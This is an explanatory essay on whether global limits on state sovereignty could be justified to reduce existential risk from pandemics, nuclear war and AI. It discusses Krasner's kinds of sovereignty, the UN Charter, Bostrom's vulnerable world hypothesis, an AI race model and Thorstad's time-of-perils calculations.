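# Existential risk and state sovereignty: whether global limits on states could be justified, and whether there is a critical period for adopting them

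## Sovereignty, existential risk and the argument in outline

Some dangers, such as a nuclear war between great powers, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, could kill everyone wherever they begin. International law leaves most decisions about these dangers to individual states. Writers in philosophy, international relations and AI policy have asked whether the rest of the world could be justified in preventing states from making some of those decisions alone. A further question is whether there is a limited period in which adopting such limits would shape humanity's long-run future far more than adopting them later.

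Suppose a government runs a laboratory that alters viruses, and scientists abroad have good reason to think that an escaped strain could kill everyone. Other governments ask to send inspectors, but the host government refuses. The laboratory is on the host's territory and breaks no treaty the host has signed, and the army wants it kept secret. What may the other governments do?

*What if states don't listen?*, an essay written for a criticism contest in the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), imagines a "State X" that invests in dangerous biological or AI research, or attracts researchers who know that nobody there will prosecute them. The essay argues that states fail to act on a global danger because they do not know about it, cannot afford to deal with it, see too little reason to, or flatly refuse. Research, aid and lobbying address the first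 three causes, but the movement had almost no way to deal with flat refusal. The essay's real example is far milder. Between July 2005 and December 2007, Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 influenza, the most of any country, with 81 percent of them fatal, and its government barred scientists from sharing the samples with foreign laboratories.

The AI version of the case is more recent. A dangerous system built in any one jurisdiction would threaten all the others. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sketches an agreement under which states would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Each state would have to let others check its data centers, perhaps including military ones, and Barnett thinks major powers may find this politically unacceptable.

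### Four kinds of sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's final authority within its territory and its freedom from outside authority. This freedom is called external sovereignty. Authority here means more than strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a right to command and be obeyed that comes from a source others acknowledge, today usually a body of law.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner found that people use the one word for four different things. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates them as follows:

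- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state, and how well it actually regulates behavior.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, whether goods, people, ideas or germs.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can make treaties.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from the territory. Krasner's article calls it "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the idea. The older name has stuck.

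A state can have some of these without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, but no outside power ran its institutions. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full recognition, but the Soviet Union interfered heavily in their domestic affairs. *What if states don't listen?* cites Krasner for the view that a state needs all four to be sovereign, but Krasner argues nearly the opposite. The error matters because, if a state did need all four, a single foreign inspector would end its sovereignty.

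Inspections, foreign courts and binding votes all affect Westphalian sovereignty. A treaty that makes states track AI chips or pathogen samples across borders affects interdependence sovereignty, and may well strengthen it, because the parties help one another police this movement. Rules that oblige a government to license its laboratories affect domestic sovereignty, but they also depend on it, because a government that does not control its territory cannot comply even if it wants to. In Krasner's account, limits that stronger states impose on a weaker one also violate international legal sovereignty, which rests on the freedom to agree or decline.

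Consent complicates the question of whether a limit infringes a state's sovereignty. Krasner holds that the members of the European Union have compromised their Westphalian sovereignty by using their legal sovereignty to sign treaties. Spruyt (2017) defines Westphalian sovereignty as excluding any higher authority except one the state has voluntarily recognized, so an agreed inspection would not infringe it. The dispute is partly about definitions, but it shows why a *consented limit*, which a state has agreed to and can usually leave, raises much less objection than an *imposed limit*, applied to a state that refuses it.

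The neighbors in the laboratory case have a claim of their own. Their authority at home is intact, but they cannot keep an escaped virus out, so the host is exercising its Westphalian sovereignty at the expense of their interdependence sovereignty.

### What the Charter allows

On its face, the United Nations Charter of 1945 favors a government that refuses global limits. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the organization from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A possible laboratory leak is not an armed attack, and how far a threat short of attack can justify force has long been disputed.

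But Article 2(7) has a wide exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Article 39 lets the Security Council determine that a "threat to the peace" exists, a phrase the Charter does not define. The Council may then cut off the state's trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41) and, if it judges those measures inadequate, act by air, sea or land (Article 42). Under Article 25, all members have agreed to carry out its decisions. So international law already allows limits to be imposed on states, by force if necessary.

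The obstacle is the permanent members' veto. Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally. Barnett names the United States and China as the primary actors in AI development, and both hold vetoes. The Council could therefore in principle force a small state without allies to open its laboratories, but it could not force the two countries that matter most for AI to do so.

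### Existential risk, global governance and world government

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an irreversible loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. *Existential risk* is the chance of such a catastrophe, usually stated per century. Extinction alone is not an adequate definition because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. The catastrophe would be dying out early. The second half of the definition covers futures with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, therefore distinguishes existential risk from the narrower extinction risk.

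The wider definition can support arguments both for and against limiting state sovereignty. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, so an authority created to prevent such catastrophes could itself cause one. The definition also depends on a value judgment, because people with different values would interpret "most of what the future could have been worth" differently.

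*Global governance* covers all the rules and bodies that coordinate states, with or without power to compel them. A *world government* would be a single authority above all states, able to make and enforce binding rules. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, use "world system of governance" for any set of global institutions that would make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority its members regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. The term covers arrangements from a voluntary union of states to a world state with a monopoly of force. Jebari and Adler treat these as much alike for the purpose of reducing extinction risk, but they differ greatly in what a government would have to give up.

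Political philosophers considered this question centuries ago, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute sovereignty within a state, saw less need for a sovereign over states, but thought leagues between them lawful and "profitable for the time they last". In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes form a permanent congress to judge their disputes and join in arms against any member that defied it. Kant proposed a federation of free states that would have no state-like power. Most modern advocates of world government want to add to the present system gradually rather than dismantle it.

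A limit on sovereignty is any arrangement that ends a state's sole control over a decision, so it need not involve a world state. *What if states don’t listen?* responds similarly to readers who suspect it of advocating global government, pointing out that the human rights agreements and rules of war adopted after the Second World War restrict states and did not require a world government.

### A scale of limits

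Limits run from a duty to send in a form to an air strike.

| Limit | What the state gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Secrecy about what it is doing | National reports under human rights conventions |
| Inspection | Control over who sees its facilities | US and Soviet monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties |
| Binding rules with a right to leave | Freedom to act otherwise while it remains a party | The European Convention on Human Rights |
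| Majority decisions | Its veto over new rules | Qualified majority voting in the European Union |
| Sanctions | Trade, transport or diplomatic ties, until it complies | Article 41 of the UN Charter |
| Force | Control of the activity, or of territory | Article 42 of the UN Charter |

This order is rough. A government gives up less when it is outvoted on a minor regulation than when it opens a weapons laboratory to inspectors. The levels also overlap, since a state may be able to leave a body that decides by majority.

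Weaker limits on sovereignty are easy to accept partly because they may change nothing. Krasner reports that by September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments and the United States only six. These totals were no guide to how the two governments treated their citizens. A right to leave also weakens limits, because a state can withdraw when others try to enforce them. The Greek military regime withdrew from the Council of Europe after European investigators found that it had violated human rights and the Council threatened to expel it.

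Krasner also classifies limits by how they arise. In a *convention*, rulers accept outside scrutiny regardless of what others do. In a *contract*, they accept it only if the other parties comply. *Coercion* relies on threats, and in *imposition* the target is too weak to resist. Inspections of AI or weapons programs would be contracts, because no major power is likely to open its sites unless its rivals open theirs. Each state's consent would therefore depend on *verification*, the means by which the parties check on one another.

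Consent can be hard to distinguish from pressure. After losing a war with Turkey in 1897, Greece could not service its debts or pay the indemnity. To get new loans, it accepted a commission, with one member from each major power, which took absolute control of revenues including those from salt, matches, playing cards and the customs at Piraeus. Krasner's article presents this as a contract, but one member of the Greek parliament argued that it suspended the country's independence.

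### The five premises

The argument's conclusion is that states should adopt limits on sovereignty within a particular period, because doing so would decide how the long-run future goes. The argument has five premises.

1. The risk is large, and states deciding alone will not reduce it enough.
2. There is a limited period in which limits would achieve what later limits could not.
3. The gains would last.
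4. The limits would be permissible and would do more good than harm.
5. States would accept the limits, or could be brought to, and the limits would hold.

The opening premise makes two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If true, Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would support both. It holds that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilization unless policing and global governance become much stronger. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance (2026)* argues for the second claim in the case of AI, on the grounds that a regulatory gap in one country can endanger all countries and that no international mechanism could quickly halt a dangerous system. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, in *A system under stress*, agree that outdated and fragmented institutions leave humanity exposed, but they call for renewed legitimacy,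 stronger cooperation and better anticipation. Governments could provide much of that without giving up control over any decision, and if ordinary cooperation is enough, limits on sovereignty would add little.

Premise 2 is that there is a *critical period*, a limited time in which adopting a measure has a far larger effect on the long run than adopting it later would. Barnett gives a reason to think this is true of AI. A state's refusal of inspection and a lack of will to enforce the rules are both reversible, since governments change their minds. But Barnett rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Governments that accepted inspection after that point would be inspecting for something they could no longer contain. Where no such irreversible step is at stake, delay may be wiser, because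 the limits would still be worth having later and there would be time to learn which ones work.

Some arithmetic shows what the third premise contributes. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the probability of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century is about one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 percent. Limits that removed the risk for one century and then ended would raise the chance to (5/6)^9, or about 19 percent. Limits that held the risk at one in a hundred per century throughout would raise it to about 90 percent. Temporary limits might still save billions of living people, which is an excellent reason for a treaty, but they would not determine whether humanity survives in the long run.

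A limit that would work may still be unjustified. Bombing the laboratory might lower the risk but also kill people who had no say in its work, or start the kind of war that everyone wanted to avoid. *What if states don't listen?* is by a citizen of a country that has suffered American military intervention, who is therefore wary of such measures and proposes weighing sovereignty against survival as competing goods. Premise 4 requires that this weighing favor the limits, even when the risk of a permanent tyranny is included, and that the means be ones that states may rightly use.

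The most practical of the five matters is whether states would accept the limits. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification of AI today, but would be more likely to if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. They would have to change their minds before the critical period ended. *What if states don't listen?* argues that poor prospects are no reason to leave the subject unstudied. That is a fair defense of research, but a limit prevents nothing if no important state accepts it or if the first serious violator escapes it.

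All five premises must also be true of the same limit. Someone could easily support premise 5 with a duty to report in mind, but premise 3 with a world state that has a monopoly of force in mind. A stronger limit could reduce the risk more, and its effects might last longer, but it is harder to justify and to get accepted. Even someone who found every premise fairly convincing should be cautious about the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent.

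## Why independent states may fail to prevent a catastrophe

Premise 1 is that the risk is large and that states deciding alone will not reduce it enough. Most of the theory concerns the second part, and describes how sensible governments can produce more danger than any of them wants. Each may invest too little in safety that all share, rivals may cut corners for fear of losing a race, and a single careless state may cause the disaster that the others worked to prevent.

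### Underfunded safety

A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. *What if states don't listen?* treats lower existential risk as a public good and suggests considering it from states' point of view, since they would have to supply it.

A hypothetical program to detect new pathogens would cost $10 billion a year and prevent $100 billion a year in expected losses worldwide. A country that would suffer 5 percent of those losses would gain only $5 billion a year from the program, so it would not pay the full $10 billion alone. In a world of twenty such countries, none would fund the program, and together they would miss out on a net gain of $90 billion a year. All twenty would be better off if each paid half a billion, but each would do even better if only the others paid. Future generations have the most to gain from avoiding extinction, but governments are not accountable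 to them.

Free-riding does not always stop a country from acting alone. A country that would suffer a quarter of the losses would gain $25 billion and should fund the program by itself. Extinction is also a special case because it would kill everyone in every country. If a country of 100 million people could lower the yearly chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 1,000 of its own citizens a year, and might well think that worth a large sum even if no other country contributed. Where governments spend almost nothing on such measures, ignorance and short political horizons may explain more than free-riding does. Better advice and domestic politics could address both without limiting sovereignty.

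### Races

Fear of a rival can make a government accept hardship for its people. In 1965, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, promised that if India built a nuclear bomb, his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get one too. Such fear can also make a government accept risks to its own survival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for a race to build the first powerful AI.

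In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

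Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

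With µ at 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster.

More information can increase the risk of catastrophe. For two teams with full enmity and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. A duty to report progress on AI, one of the milder limits on sovereignty, could therefore make a race more dangerous if it showed governments how close their rivals were without binding anyone to a safety standard.

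The model assumes that one winner takes everything, and the risk it predicts depends heavily on µ, which nobody knows how to measure. The teams also need not be states. Two companies in one country could race, and their own government could stop them. The model supports limits on sovereignty only if the competitors answer to different governments that cannot otherwise agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

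### The weakest link

For some dangers, everyone's safety depends on the least careful state. Suppose each of 20 states has a 1 percent chance per year of causing the disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them causes it in a given year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. Over ten years, it is about 87 percent.

A state that eliminates its own risk alone lowers the yearly total only from 18.2 to 17.4 percent, a small benefit for an expensive reform. If 19 states do so together, the total falls to 1 percent, so agreement among most states is very valuable even if one refuses. But the last state still matters in the long run, because a constant risk of 1 percent a year amounts to about 63 percent over a century.

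Dangerous work may also move to the holdout, as in the example of State X, and the holdout's 1 percent risk would then rise as the other states tightened their rules. But if the 20 risks tend to occur together, for example because every state relies on the same faulty equipment, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than 18 percent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) adds private individuals to the list of dangers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a drawn ball back.

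The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal.
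- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. That death toll would be more than twice that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, as a share of population, but civilization might recover from such devastation. A reader could therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that states will let an existential catastrophe happen. Bostrom also mentions a version about existential catastrophe. He does not argue that the main version is true, but he thinks it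 would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Black balls could do their damage in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing inside states, and global governance where a state will not police |
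| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight harm | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, and stronger policing only in some cases |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, deadly flaw | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Neither directly; more caution and better risk assessment |

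In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set one off with household materials such as glass and metal. Secrecy would fail because others would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. The remaining option is surveillance, which Bostrom illustrates with a camera and microphone worn around every neck. Surveillance on that scale would also be dangerous.

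A government could in principle run such a system at home without any limit on its sovereignty. But if a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, one state could endanger people everywhere by declining to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom writes that even one such failure would be unacceptable. This applies the weakest-link argument to domestic policing, and it would justify outside control over matters that governments now regard as entirely their own.

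In the "safe first strike" scenario, states could cause a catastrophe even if no individual were malicious. Many nuclear strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, once each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines seemed especially helpful because people widely believed that an attacker could not destroy them all at once. Bostrom notes that this belief may have been wrong, and quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If both sides had been confident of finding each other's submarines, and missile launches had been hard to detect, each would have had reason to attack first. Better domestic surveillance would not have helped, and Bostrom thinks it could even make such conflicts worse, since the bloodiest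 wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, emissions build up slowly, so governments could punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escaped. The main difficulty is getting enough governments to do this. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might take a collectively ruinous action to save less than 1 percent of their annual income.

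Some apparent accidents result from races between states. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance that it would and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Such calculations can also be badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8, but the bomb yielded 15.

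Bostrom concludes that these possibilities provide a "pro tanto reason", one that other considerations may outweigh, to strengthen policing and global governance. He adds that "we have not settled whether these things would be desirable all-things-considered". The less probable the hypothesis is, the weaker this reason becomes. It also does not favor limits that states agree to over limits imposed on them. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

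### States that refuse

*What if states don't listen?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, distinguishes states that refuse outright to act from those held back by ignorance, lack of means or weak incentives. Its recent examples come from the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) had revised its rules in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, but it still relied on naming and shaming governments that ignored its advice. This had little effect. Governments could disregard the WHO and still count on its help, because everyone else wanted the virus eliminated everywhere.

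The essay's other main case is Indonesia's refusal to share samples of H5N1 influenza, which the essay dates to 2008. But according to Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Indonesia began withholding samples from the WHO in late 2006. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had supplied, and the WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries they came from. Indonesia wanted access to vaccines it could not otherwise afford.

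The law did not clearly require Indonesia to share virus samples. The WHO's influenza network had operated for decades without a treaty. The health regulations of 1969 did not cover influenza, and the revised ones, in force from June 2007, required states to provide "public health information". The United States held that this included samples, though this is not explicit in the text. Indonesia also cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognizes states' sovereign control over their biological resources. Fidler doubts that the convention was meant for viruses that governments are trying to eradicate.

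In March 2007, the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make vaccines. Indonesia still withheld its H5N1 samples, and *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) reports that other developing countries supported Indonesia. That September, Indonesia shared some samples from two fatal cases in Bali. WHO members reached a general settlement on 24 May 2011, when they unanimously adopted a framework that paired virus sharing with better access to vaccines (WHO, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*). WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that more than 100 supply agreements have been signed since then and that about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production has been secured.

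Indonesia was therefore bargaining, so it is a poor example of a state that will not listen. Its refusal came from weak incentives, and better terms largely resolved it without anyone imposing a limit on the state. But the settlement took more than four years, and a pandemic strain could have emerged in that time. The settlement also rewarded Indonesia for withholding virus samples, and Fidler observed as early as 2008 that the dispute had shown governments how useful withholding could be.

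The settlement covers only influenza. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that in 2016 Brazilian law hindered access to Zika samples until the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect their own. The WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they are still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

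### Doubts about the urn

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

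This is good evidence against a steady rise in what individuals can do, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one exceptional invention, even without an earlier trend. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because no record of past inventions could refute it. Hanson's doubt concerns individuals and small groups, whereas arms races and free-riding involve states that already have destructive power.

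Hanson also doubts that stronger global governance would help. He warns that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, because equally extreme scenarios may favor less governance. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He also criticizes Bostrom for looking for new benefits of governance without looking for new drawbacks. Bostrom concedes that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which leaves this objection unanswered. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further and argues that a politically united world would add little safety.

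Another criticism is that the urn analogy leaves out protective inventions. Vaccines, better masks and cheap detectors could make an engineered virus far less dangerous, and some defenders of rapid progress conclude that faster research would be safer. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the protection against it, and the risk of disaster in between is 2 percent a year. The total risk is about 18 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the total risk about 10 percent.

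Bostrom does allow for protective inventions. He describes vulnerabilities that open and later close, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he replies that some dangers, perhaps including nuclear explosions, may have no affordable defense. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays at 2 percent when research accelerates. That risk might rise, because governments would have half as long to write rules and train inspectors. The objection is strongest for pandemics, where protection is plausible, and weak for a race in which the leading state sees no need to wait for a defense.

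A further objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization. Most terrorists have political aims that mass death would not serve, and the few people who want destruction for its own sake tend to be isolated and not very capable. Bostrom answers that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. But he notes that no group outside government is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. If a technology made mass killing possible without money, skill or a team, the rarity of people who want such destruction would no longer be reassuring.

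### Deterrence and self-interest

States may also restrain themselves. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine have them. Bostrom reports that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war has been low throughout. He also cites an estimate by Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The Cold War is a single case and cannot settle the dispute. It shows that rivals can avoid catastrophe for decades without a common authority, though nobody knows how much luck they needed.

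Deterrence also depends on technology, because it works only if an attacker can expect retaliation. Bostrom cites work by Lieber and Press suggesting that better sensors, data processing and drones now threaten states' ability to retaliate, especially states with small arsenals. The threat of retaliation also doesn't prevent accidents, though self-interest may. A deadly virus that leaked from a government's laboratory would probably kill its own citizens first, so the government has a strong reason to run the laboratory carefully.

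Governments can misjudge how dangerous an action is. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for cases where many well-meaning actors each decide whether to take a step that any of them could take alone. Suppose 20 governments consider an experiment that is far too dangerous to run, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 percent, even though all 20 want to avoid a disaster.

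## What would make a period critical

Independent states may well let a catastrophe happen eventually, which would be a reason to limit their freedom at some point, but not necessarily soon. Someone who calls a period critical may mean that existential risk is unusually high, that the chance to act will pass, or that whatever states decide now will last. Each of these can be true without the others.

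In a hypothetical standoff, two nuclear powers face a 1 percent chance of war every year for fifty years. The risk is high throughout, but they could sign an arms treaty in any of those years, and each treaty would expire after ten years.

Suppose only one country can build the machines needed to alter a certain family of viruses, but twelve countries will be able to in five years. An agreement to restrict the machines would need one government's signature today and twelve then, so the opportunity to restrict them is shrinking. But the viruses will stay harmless for decades, and the next government could cancel the agreement.

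Persistence can also occur alone. Suppose governments draw up a charter for mining on the Moon that only a unanimous vote can amend. The charter would probably last a very long time, but lunar mining endangers nobody, and the governments could agree on the same text as easily in fifty years as today.

Premise 2 concerns the difference between acting now and acting later. Delay matters when risk is high, because humanity may not survive it, and when an opportunity is closing, because the measure may no longer be available. The fact that a measure would last does not by itself make delay matter, since a permanent charter adopted in fifty years would be just as permanent. It makes a period critical only if someone else may settle the matter first, because a lasting bad arrangement would prevent a good one.

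### A model with constant risk

A simple model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski can quantify these claims. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses it to examine whether reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. The model can also compare limits that states adopt now with limits they adopt later.

It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that humanity faces the same risk, *r*, in each century it reaches. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value comes afterward. Humanity then survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by *v*:

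*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 percent per century, which Thorstad uses as a typical pessimistic estimate, the future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings this century's value, *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The measure is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

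The level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. Halving a 20 percent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*, while halving a 2 percent risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50*v*. Both gains equal 0.5*v*, the value of half a century. Removing a single percentage point, however, is worth less when the starting risk is higher. It is worth 0.05*v* at 20 percent and 0.5*v* at 2 percent.

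In this model, a measure that affects only this century is worth at most *v*, even if it removes the risk completely. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad grants that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. A temporary limit on sovereignty could be justified in the same way, even if it didn't settle the long-run future.

### A time of perils

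The result can change dramatically if the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's second model, risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Let *S* be the value of a future that starts at the lower level. If the later risk is 0.01 percent per century, *S* is 9,999*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)*S*

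The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than *fv*, and the second covers the safe future. The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but humanity must still survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries to reach *S*.

With *r* at 20 percent, Thorstad's figures for a measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth are:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
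|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

(The text of both papers attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1 percent. This is a slip, since the formula and the papers' own tables give 16.)

With constant risk, the same measure would be worth 0.1*v*. A time of perils can therefore make it 1,600 times as valuable, but only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who can each expect a long and happy life if they survive a dangerous period. One has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and the other has the same daily chance for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die regardless, and would do better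 to enjoy the time left.

If the time of perils is short, reducing risk can also become more valuable as the risk rises, rather than less. Suppose the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20*v* when *r* is 2 percent and 160*v* when it is 20 percent. The safe-future term grows with *r* until *r* reaches 1/*N*. Thorstad's conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore depends on doubting that the perils will be short.

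Thorstad does doubt it. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful. One answer is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending would drive risk toward zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, although most pessimists worry about technology. The model also assumes that the world spends the best possible amount on safety. States that free-ride on one another will spend too little, so even if Aschenbrenner is right about the economics, this fall in risk may depend on cooperation between governments.

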